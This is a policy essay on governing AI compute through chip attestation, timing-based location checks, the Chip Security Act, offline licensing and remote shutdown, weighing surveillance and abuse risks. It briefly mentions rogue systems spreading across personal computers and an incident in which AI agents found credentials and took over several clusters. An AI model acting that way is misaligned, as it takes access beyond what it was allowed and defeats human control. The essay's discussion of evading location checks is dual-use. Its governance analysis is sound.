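A government that cannot accept these gaps will want powers over far more than hosted models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what it would take to halt dangerous AI development and use across the world. It compares five plans, including a ban on making new AI chips and a scheme in which states deter one another with threats of sabotage. All five need substantial control over computing, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Most also require limits on releasing open weights, and most rely on technology that had no working prototype at the time.

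Some measures target people more than machines. Governments might track where leading researchers are and whom they work for, monitor their computers, and ban lines of research that would make AI more efficient. They might also limit sales of powerful home computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer machines, but doubt this would be possible if dangerous models had already spread widely or could run on little hardware.

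In an emergency, authorities would first have to find the machines running a rogue system. To stop it from renting more, they might require cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites to verify customers' identities, or at least to verify that each customer is human. Last resorts include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. The paper suggests these only as subjects for research, and says it is unclear whether anything could stop a system that had spread across personal computers.

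The paper gives tracking researchers its highest grade for technological readiness, meaning there are no technical obstacles, and gives location tracking built into chips its lowest. A government in a hurry might therefore start by tracking researchers, because the tools already exist. A police force that knows where every leading AI scientist is and what is on their computers could use that knowledge against dissidents among them.

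Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that early, targeted oversight could avoid much more invasive controls later. This is a good argument for recording chip shipments now, because chips become harder to trace the longer governments wait. It is a much weaker argument for watching researchers, since that power would be dangerous whenever governments gained it.

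A ban on making new chips might need the least surveillance of the five plans. Advanced chips come from a few dozen large factories, and rival states could check from outside that production had stopped. The paper suggests controls on existing chips and on research would help but might not be necessary. The ban would deny new hardware to everybody, including people with harmless uses for it. This loss would be so visible that a government would struggle to impose the ban in secret or pretend it was aimed at one offender.

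## Verifying chips without exposing their users

Most plans for controlling AI through its hardware need information about chips already in use. Officials may want to know which chips a company has, what software controls them and which country they are in. Remote attestation can provide some of this information through a cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is inside or outside a given region. Neither technique switches chips off, but both create records about who owns computing power, and a government can misuse those records without issuing a shutdown order.

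### How a chip proves what it is

Mobile phones already use a simple version of this idea. Each phone sends a unique identification number when it joins a network, and the network turns the phone away if someone has reported that number stolen. The comparison comes from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A thief who copies another phone's number can get past such a check. Attestation relies instead on a secret that the chip can use but should never reveal. It takes five steps:

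1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with the public key, but only the chip can produce them.
2. The chip measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and its settings. Measuring a program means reducing it to a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the program.
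3. A distant verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs this number together with the measurements. Because the number is new, the owner cannot replay a reply recorded before a change to the firmware.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, offers data centre operators a similar check as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. A program on the customer's machine collects the signed measurements, and Nvidia compares them with reference values it created when it built the firmware. The customer gets a pass or fail result daily or on demand. The check works on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips but not on the older Hopper generation.

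Passing the check is good evidence that a genuine chip answered and that nobody has altered its firmware or settings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the kind of fraud this would help detect. American prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left the country. A dummy server could not pass the check because it cannot sign a challenge.

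Passing attestation does not show what a computation is for. A chip helping to design a vaccine and one helping to design a weapon can have identical firmware and return identical measurements. A verifier could demand more fingerprints, such as those of the operating system or the model's weights, but a known model can do both harmless and harmful work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved both whether secure hardware can reliably attest to the data it is processing and how to keep such hardware from enabling needlessly broad surveillance. Progress on attesting to data would make preventing such surveillance more urgent.

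All of this depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Attestation identifies a chip but not its location. Satellite positioning works poorly inside data centres, and its signals can be faked. One team of researchers built equipment to do this for about $200, and another used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Timing is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light.

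In a timing check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. The signal has to travel there and back. If the whole exchange takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark must satisfy

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, light covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The real distance is usually shorter, because signing the reply takes time and cables seldom run straight.

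Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre gives a tighter limit on a chip's distance, but an owner with a fast radio or laser link could exceed that speed. No signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, though IAPS expects that using this speed would often, perhaps in more than half of cases, leave honest owners unable to prove that their chips are close enough.

IAPS illustrates the method with real internet delays and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and makes a location in China implausible. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 km. That range includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the result justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. If the calculation assumed that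 signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the chip in Tokyo would be about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so this stricter calculation could not rule it out without another landmark closer to the chip.

Using several landmarks narrows the area. Suppose landmark B is 1,200 km east of landmark A, and a chip answers A in 10 milliseconds and B in four. At fibre speed, those times put the chip within 1,000 km of A and 400 km of B. It must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 200 km wide and 620 km long. If the reply to B takes a detour and arrives after eight milliseconds, B's circle grows to 800 km and the overlap to about 600 km by 1,300 km. The larger area still contains the chip but is much less useful for locating it.

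Data often takes detours, so a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, may travel 11,050 km. IAPS also found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took slightly longer on average than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. A slow reply is therefore only weak evidence that a chip is far away. A fast reply is strong evidence that it is near, so timing can rule out distant places much better than it can prove an address.

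More ambitious systems estimate a chip's most likely position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using past delays to map where a chip probably is, which could help near the border of a restricted country. With excellent landmark coverage, the best methods have a median error below 10 km. But these estimates are easier to fool than a simple distance limit. In one experiment, attackers who delayed their replies moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift it by about 700 km. A private fibre line can also make replies arrive faster than the system expects from ordinary internet traffic.

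Timing-based tracking has developed quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it was two to four years away and called its precision relatively low. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald included it among methods that governments could introduce in about one year. They estimated that firmware would cost under $1 million and landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The checks start only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they miss diversion during shipping or storage.

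CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* likewise found the cost feasible, though "non-trivial", and concluded that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also found significant shortcomings that supporters had given too little attention, and recommended physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported advanced AI chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

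Later versions of the bill give Commerce more time and more flexibility. The original gave it 180 days to impose the main requirement, according to the legislative news site Legis1. An amendment printed by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that August allowed a year but still required a mechanism that permits location verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also allows a year, but it counts periodic audits at the buyer's site as a security mechanism. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could therefore choose inspections and never require a timing check. She objects that a year is too long and that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

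The committee approved the bill a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and this effort was under way in the Senate by July (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, would newly require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

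Nvidia's position has shifted. Its slogan against built-in controls was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

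Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional service in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, while Congress was scrutinising how its chips reached China, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips. This makes it hard to argue that verification is infeasible when operators cooperate. Catching an owner who is trying to hide a chip is harder, and the industry's doubts about that are more reasonable.

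The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to Nvidia's slogan by saying that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. The clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add such a mechanism voluntarily, and another law could require one.

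Supporters also argue that verification would let the United States approve more exports, because officials could be more confident about where the chips end up. Critics doubt that location is worth so much effort. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. A chip can indeed stay where it belongs while the wrong person uses it remotely, a problem that Commerce's new remote-access rules address separately. A location check can still help find chips that smugglers have physically moved, and CSET considers it indisputable that such smuggling is happening.

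### What a government could learn

Attestation and timing checks can both work without revealing what anyone typed into a model. The danger comes from collecting many small facts about the machines in one place.

| Information collected | What a government could learn | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identities and a registry of owners | Who has advanced chips, and how many | Mapping independent computing power and finding operators to seize or intimidate |
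| Measurements of firmware and settings | Who has changed the software on their chips | Accepting only software that the government has approved |
| Location checks | Roughly where chips are, and when they move or stop answering | Putting pressure on foreign operators, or on those in a rebellious province |
| Health and usage data | Which chips are busy, and how much power they use | Guessing who is training a large model and when to intervene |

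IAPS says that location verification would not allow invasive, unilateral monitoring, because owners themselves would make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. Owners can unplug a chip or refuse to answer. But in the same study, IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to detect large clusters of chips, and it leaves open what oversight would protect civil liberties. A registry of chip locations that helps regulators find secret training projects would also help a dishonest regulator find the machines on which a banned newspaper runs its own model.

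Refusing to answer may also be impractical. In November 2026, Commerce began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He also said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his company win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). His customers have an ordinary commercial reason to cooperate. A company that hosts a dissident group would face the same pressure if an official quietly made its next shipment depend on dropping that customer. The pressure would be greater if failing a check could disable the company's chips.

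Foreign buyers may see the checks as a threat even if American officials never abuse them. In 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The buyer's own government is also a risk, because once an operator in Malaysia keeps location and usage records for Washington, Malaysian police can demand them too.

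Approved-software rules could do the most damage to free expression. Attestation compares a chip's measurements with a list of acceptable ones, so whoever writes the list decides what passes. A list that covers only the firmware needed for a location check gives its author little power over users. If a later regulation added the operating system and the AI model, the author could reject every model that lacked the government's content filter. Users of open-weight models would then lose much of their protection against censorship, even though their copies were unchanged. A law can reduce this risk by naming the components that officials may ask about and letting operators run any software on top of them.

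### Designs that reveal less

An official enforcing export controls needs to know that a chip is outside a restricted country, not which building it is in. A landmark could compare each reply's delay with a preset limit, report only "yes" or "not shown", and delete the timing. "Not shown" is more accurate than "no" because a slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved. IAPS estimates that several landmarks would be enough for each region far from restricted countries, such as North America or Western Europe. A "yes" there would therefore reveal little more than the chip's general area.

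This privacy is weaker near a region's border. Gdansk, Poland, is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a chip's reply within about one millisecond to show that the chip is not in Kaliningrad. A "yes" would therefore reveal the chip's city. Yes-or-no answers also protect little if officials can choose new regions at will. Ten questions, each halving the area, could narrow a chip's position from the whole European Union to about 4,000 square kilometres if the timing were precise enough. The regions should therefore be few and hard to change. But investigators would then lose details that might help them trace a smuggling network, and would have to follow up more unclear results by hand.

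Who runs the checks matters as much as what they reveal. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's location technology uses delays to servers that Nvidia runs, although Nvidia also profits from selling the chips. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the landmarks instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would address Nvidia's conflict but not the government's, since the operator would need Commerce's approval to stay in business. If three independent bodies each ran their own landmarks and released a result only when two agreed, no single body could invent a failed check. Disagreements would delay results, and if each body needed a full network, Avellar and Grunewald's estimate implies a total cost of $7.5 million to $37.5 million a year.

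Dividing up the registry is harder. If each seller kept its own records, nobody would have a complete map of computing power, but investigators could easily lose track of a chip after its second sale. CSET wants one entity to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. As a compromise, a central list could hold serial numbers and permitted regions, while sellers kept owners' names and disclosed them only when an investigator had grounds to ask. This would slow some investigations, and it would work only if resellers kept honest records.

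Open firmware would let outside experts check that a location function answers challenges and does nothing else. Nvidia has published the source code of its read-only Fleet Intelligence program, and customers can inspect the data it collects. The published code does not show what happens to the data after it reaches Nvidia. If the chip's own firmware were also published, attestation could show users that the chip runs the published version. Manufacturers would have to reveal some trade secrets and pay for independent reviews, and attackers could search the same code for flaws.

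A rule against logging content would have fewer drawbacks, because for a timing check the verifier needs to know only which chip answered, whether the signature was valid and how long the reply took. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including usage, power consumption and errors, because its main purpose is to help operators maintain their machines. TechSpot describes a central dashboard that shows this information alongside the chips' physical location. An operator could run the legal check in a separate program that never receives the maintenance data. The operator would then have to maintain two programs, and the government would lose the chance to spot suspicious patterns of use.

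Public records of queries could expose abuse that the verification checks cannot prevent. Each entry could list the agency that made the query, the number of chips, the region, the legal ground and the result. The landmark operators should keep the record, because a ministry could omit its own embarrassing requests. Publishing entries immediately might warn smugglers that investigators were interested in their supplier, so the operators could publish totals at once and details some months later. But that delay would let an abusive government harass a small operator for months before the public could see it.

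Some checks can avoid continuous tracking. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and asking their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If an operator has diverted a tenth of its chips and officials request 30, the chance that at least one of those is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Officials would not learn what the chips had been used for. The method still needs a registry, and embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise fakes. Owners would lose the use of the chips for some days, but data centres already replace faulty chips routinely, and the government could lend substitutes.

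## Chip licences and remote deactivation

A chip that fails a location check keeps working unless somebody has also built a way to stop it. The manufacturer or a regulator could send the chip a signed command to shut down. Alternatively, the chip could require a licence and stop working if nobody renews it before it expires.

An owner can block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a licensed chip will still stop when its licence runs out. Licences are therefore the better tool against smugglers, but they are also easier to abuse quietly. A log can show when an official sent a command, and a court can examine that act, whereas an official can let a licence lapse by leaving an application unanswered and blaming a backlog. Licences also carry a risk for honest owners even when nobody abuses them. If the office that issues them closed for a month, licensed chips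 would begin to shut down as their licences ran out, while chips that stop only on command would keep running.

### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence. Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put the idea forward in reports published in January 2024. That April Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to some chips it had already sold. It works as follows:

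1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier that is very hard to change, and puts the regulator's public key in the firmware.
2. The owner sends the identifier to the regulator, by email if need be. The regulator returns a small file containing the identifier, a licence number and an allowance of use, all under the regulator's signature.
3. The chip checks the signature and the identifier. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, which prevents the owner from using one licence twice.
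4. The chip records the number and adds the allowance to a usage counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero the chip halts, reports that it has no licence, and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The method is "offline" because the chip never needs an internet connection; the owner can carry the file to it by hand. Petrie's chip stops completely at step five, while chips in other versions would only slow down.

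How long a licence lasts depends on what the counter counts. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the regulator wants to let it run for 30 days. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the licence must allow

10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations.

That allowance covers 30 days of continuous work at full speed. A chip that averages 40% of its top speed would take 75 days to use it, so a regulator who planned monthly checks would hear from the chip's owner less than half as often as intended. Petrie instead counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they track running time more closely and every AI chip can count them. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use in six to seven days.

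A chip loses whatever is left of its licence when it is switched off, because storing the balance without power would require memory that the owner cannot tamper with. A data centre with frequent power cuts would therefore need more licences than one with a reliable supply, and would depend more on the regulator.

### What the length of a licence decides

Chips with shorter licences stop sooner after a regulator refuses renewal. The table below covers a hypothetical set of 100,000 chips that run all the time, with evenly spaced expiry dates and no spare licences.

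| Length of licence | Average time until a refused chip stops | Renewals per year | Chips that stop if the issuing office fails for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 1.2 million | 3% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 5.2 million | 14% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 36.5 million | All |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 876 million | All |

Monthly licences would be quick enough for most smuggling cases. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator would stop renewing their licences, and the chips would stop working after about a fortnight. But monthly licences would be far too slow for an emergency like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents went from finding Hugging Face credentials to controlling several clusters in about two days. Interrupting them would have required daily or hourly licences, and somebody would have had to know which chips to refuse.

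If the issuing office refused to renew a daily licence, the owner's chips would stop working within a day. A company with a monthly licence would have two weeks on average after a refusal to find a lawyer or move its work elsewhere. With a daily licence, it would probably do whatever the office asked and contest it later. A ministry that wanted a data centre to drop a newspaper as a customer might not even have to refuse a renewal, since it could pressure the company by renewing its licence late twice.

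Owners who fear the regulator could protect themselves by stockpiling licences. Petrie treats such stockpiling as an attack, and suggests that regulators demand remote attestation to confirm that an owner has used old licences before issuing more. A legislature could let every owner hold a fixed reserve, such as 60 days' worth, that no official may reduce. Stopping a smuggler who had kept a full reserve would then take at least two months.

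The hardware may also limit how many licences a chip can use. Petrie prefers to record used licences by burning tiny fuses in the chip that can never be restored, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse and a chip had 100 left, licences would have to last about 18 days on average to cover a five-year life. Chips without such permanent memory could instead need fresh authorisation from the regulator every time they started up. The regulator would then have to be available at all times, and it would have more control over owners.

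### Who can change the rules after a sale

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working without up-to-date firmware or, where the rules required one, an operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Users would therefore have to install updates. Mandatory updates are useful for repairing flaws, but CNAS also suggests using them to deliver new export rules, so the rules governing a chip could change after someone had bought it.

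RAND's paper describes offline licensing alongside a more rigid idea called the "fixed set", which limits how chips can be networked so that nobody can combine them into a large cluster. If the manufacturer sets that limit at the factory, the owner needs no licence renewal that an official could withhold. But the official also cannot tighten the limit when developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer chips.

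Under Petrie's firmware design, the regulator decides who gets a licence, but the manufacturer has more control over the rules. Only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, so it could switch to a different regulator by issuing a new version with a different key. A new version could also restrict what the chip does, and Petrie mentions finer controls of this kind as a possible later upgrade. Owners could not go back to the old firmware, because the chip would reject any version below a recorded minimum.

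*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more ambitious plan called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the study. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes flexHEG's main parts. A "guarantee processor" would check a chip's work against a set of rules, inside a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. The paper also considers cheaper versions that add parts to existing hardware or change only the firmware.

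Under the design in *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline, decision-makers could change FlexHEG's rules without replacing the hardware. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes that the parties to an agreement set the rules jointly. The whole design would be open source, so that each party could look for hidden functions. Two hostile governments might accept such a chip if neither could rewrite the rules alone. But the chip's owner would not be a party to their agreement, and both governments might accept a rule that served them and harmed the owner, such as a ban on training models with certain books.

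No leading manufacturer appears to sell an AI chip with a government licence of this kind, although many of the parts exist. CNAS notes that iPhones already block unauthorised apps and that Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's H100 verifies its own firmware and can reject old versions. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware licence could be ready within a year, while CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years.

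In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected one kind of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed, but the company then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from some of the cards. Petrie expects a licence to be simpler to build than this limit, because the chip would not have to detect what it was being used for.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The regulator also alleged that the chips contained kill switches, as heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports. The regulator attributed the claims to American AI experts but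 published no evidence that anyone could shut down an H20 remotely.

The suspicion had some basis in American proposals. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and CNAS had suggested putting early operating licences on chips bound for places where smuggling was likely. A Chinese buyer who had read these proposals could reasonably wonder whether Nvidia had already acted on them, and Nvidia's closed firmware would have made that hard to check.

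In a blog post published in English and Chinese, Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It rejects the comparison with a phone's remote wipe, which is optional and controlled by the user.

China dropped its objection, or at least gave it less weight than its need for chips. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The original complaint may have been partly a way to favour Chinese chipmakers, but the security concern could still be valid.

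American legislators meanwhile tried to separate tracking chips from disabling them. In June, Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a version of the Chip Security Act that keeps the disclaimer about kill switches and includes another about location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The same passage leaves Commerce's other export powers untouched, so an official who wanted chips that could be disabled might still try to demand them as a condition of an export licence.

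Nvidia has changed its position on tracking and now requires foreign firms that rent out its chips to use its monitoring software. Its chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). In 2025, Nvidia distinguished between a kill switch and software that customers choose, but these firms no longer have that choice.

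Nvidia still resists remote disabling. It told Reuters that its chips have no feature that lets Nvidia "or a remote actor" disable them, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. TechSpot reports that the monitoring software cannot switch off a chip or alter its behaviour. But if Petrie is right that a firmware update could add a licence to an H100, even a truthful denial today gives little assurance about next year, and buyers would need some protection against such an update.

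### What attackers would gain

Nvidia argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would look for. The company says its processors are used in equipment including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and television broadcasting systems.

CNAS replies that licensing needs neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door. Owners would know about the licence, and the scheme would mainly cover specialised data centre chips, which excludes most of the equipment on Nvidia's list. CNAS accepts that existing security features are not ready to withstand determined attackers. It recommends paying outsiders to attack them, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in chips already on sale.

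The danger from attackers also depends on the design. Someone who stole the key for shutdown commands could stop every chip able to receive them. A stolen licensing key could be used to forge licences, which would help smugglers but would not by itself stop anyone's chips. To stop licensed chips, attackers would usually have to keep the regulator from issuing licences until owners ran out, so long licences and reserves protect owners against sabotage as well as against the regulator.

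Petrie's design seems open to one kind of sabotage. Each chip accepts only a licence numbered higher than the last, so a thief who got a chip to load a forged licence with the highest possible number could make it reject every genuine one afterwards. A rule against large jumps in licence numbers would make this harder. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence in case one key leaks, although this could let a few of them stop the chips by refusing to sign.

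Manufacturers already hold a more dangerous key, the one that signs firmware. A thief could use it to sign firmware that ignores licences or damages the chip. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, including certificates for signing software, and demanded that the company remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Those certificates were not for chip firmware, but the demand shows how a restriction can attract attackers.

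Nvidia's argument is therefore strong against a shutdown command but weaker against a long licence with a reserve. Governments may be more concerned about tampering. Petrie concedes that someone with physical access could attack a firmware licence, though doing so on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive. A hostile state's laboratory is more likely to manage this than a university, so the licence would restrict honest owners more reliably than the adversaries it was meant for.

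### Remote disabling in other products

In spring 2022, Russian troops looted a farm machinery dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. CNN reported that some of the harvesters travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where a remote lock prevented the thieves from starting them. This is close to an ideal case for remote disabling, because the lock protected the rightful owner and damaged nothing. But the thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and were reportedly looking for someone to bypass the lock.

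A car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a similar system to disable the cars of customers who fell behind on their payments. In 2010 a former employee logged in with a colleague's account and disabled more than 100 cars. If a chip regulator's computer could revoke licences by serial number, a disgruntled clerk could also misuse it without breaking any cryptography.

Attackers can disable devices remotely even without a purpose-built off switch. As Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers entered the management network of a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They used legitimate management commands to overwrite memory in tens of thousands of modems. Customers across Europe lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. If the commands had only paused the modems,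 restoring service would have been much easier.

In 2022, several trains in Poland would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers, who reported finding hidden code that locked a train if it spent too long at the coordinates of certain repair yards, including competitors' yards. Newag, the manufacturer, denied responsibility and sued the researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI chips could similarly deactivate themselves when they enter an unauthorised area. Owners who cannot read the list of unauthorised areas cannot tell whether it includes a hostile country or a rebellious province of their own country.

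### Design choices that limit abuse

Slowing a chip does less harm than stopping it. If an expired licence cut a chip to a tenth of its speed, a hospital's AI system would still answer, but slowly, while a 90-day training run would take 900 days. This suits a regulator worried about training. It is much less effective against a hacking agent, which needs far less computing power, or against an owner with 100,000 chips, who would still have the equivalent of 10,000.

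No order should destroy hardware. In Petrie's design, a halted chip works again as soon as it receives a new licence, but tamper detection can be harsher. *flex HEGs memo* proposes disabling a chip after any attempt at physical tampering, and a clumsy repair might trigger the sensor. CNAS suggests tamper-evident chips as an intermediate step. These would show an inspector signs of tampering but could keep working. They require regular inspections, which a hostile owner may refuse.

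A manufacturer could store the licence rules in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip is sold, but then nobody could repair a flaw in them. It may be better to require owners to accept security repairs but apply new licence conditions only to chips sold later. Outside experts would have to check each repair, because a manufacturer under pressure from its government could hide a new condition inside one.

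It should also be hard to select chips by who uses them. Petrie's licences name individual chips, and he says that applications could ask for the owner's identity and the purpose of use, which would both be very useful to a censor. If one licence covered every chip of a given model, officials could not single out the company that hosts a banned newspaper, but they could not single out a smuggler either. As a compromise, the issuing office could automatically renew every chip except those on a list of serial numbers reported as stolen or diverted. An official would then have to add a chip to the list and give a reason to stop it, and could no longer do so by leaving an application unanswered.

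Finally, the owner should know what is happening. Petrie's chip already reports that it has run out of licences. It could also show how many days remain, who refused the renewal and why. A copy of the refusal, signed by the regulator, should stay in a log on the owner's machines, where no official can alter it. A smuggler would get the same notice but learn little from it, because the chip would already be slowing down.

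## Dividing control among several keyholders

Whoever can sign a chip licence or a shutdown command controls the machines that obey it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, calls the holder of the licence-signing key the governing authority. Threshold authorisation divides that authority among *n* keyholders, and the machines obey an order only if at least *k* of them, such as three of five, approve it.

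### How a threshold signature works

The underlying mathematics is secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any number. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do similar arithmetic with very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

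Secret sharing alone has a weakness. To use the key, the holders must put it back together, and the computer on which they do so then has all of it. A threshold signature avoids this. *Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023), a paper on secure messages between vehicles, uses an efficient scheme called FROST. Applied to a shutdown order, it would work like this:

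1. The holders generate their shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole private key. They publish one public key, which goes into the machines they are to control.
2. An official sends every holder the same proposed order, naming the target, the measure and the expiry date.
3. Each holder who agrees generates fresh random numbers and sends the others a commitment to them.
4. Each uses a share of the key and these numbers to compute a partial signature on that exact text.
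5. A coordinator combines *k* partial signatures into one ordinary signature, and the machine checks it with the public key.

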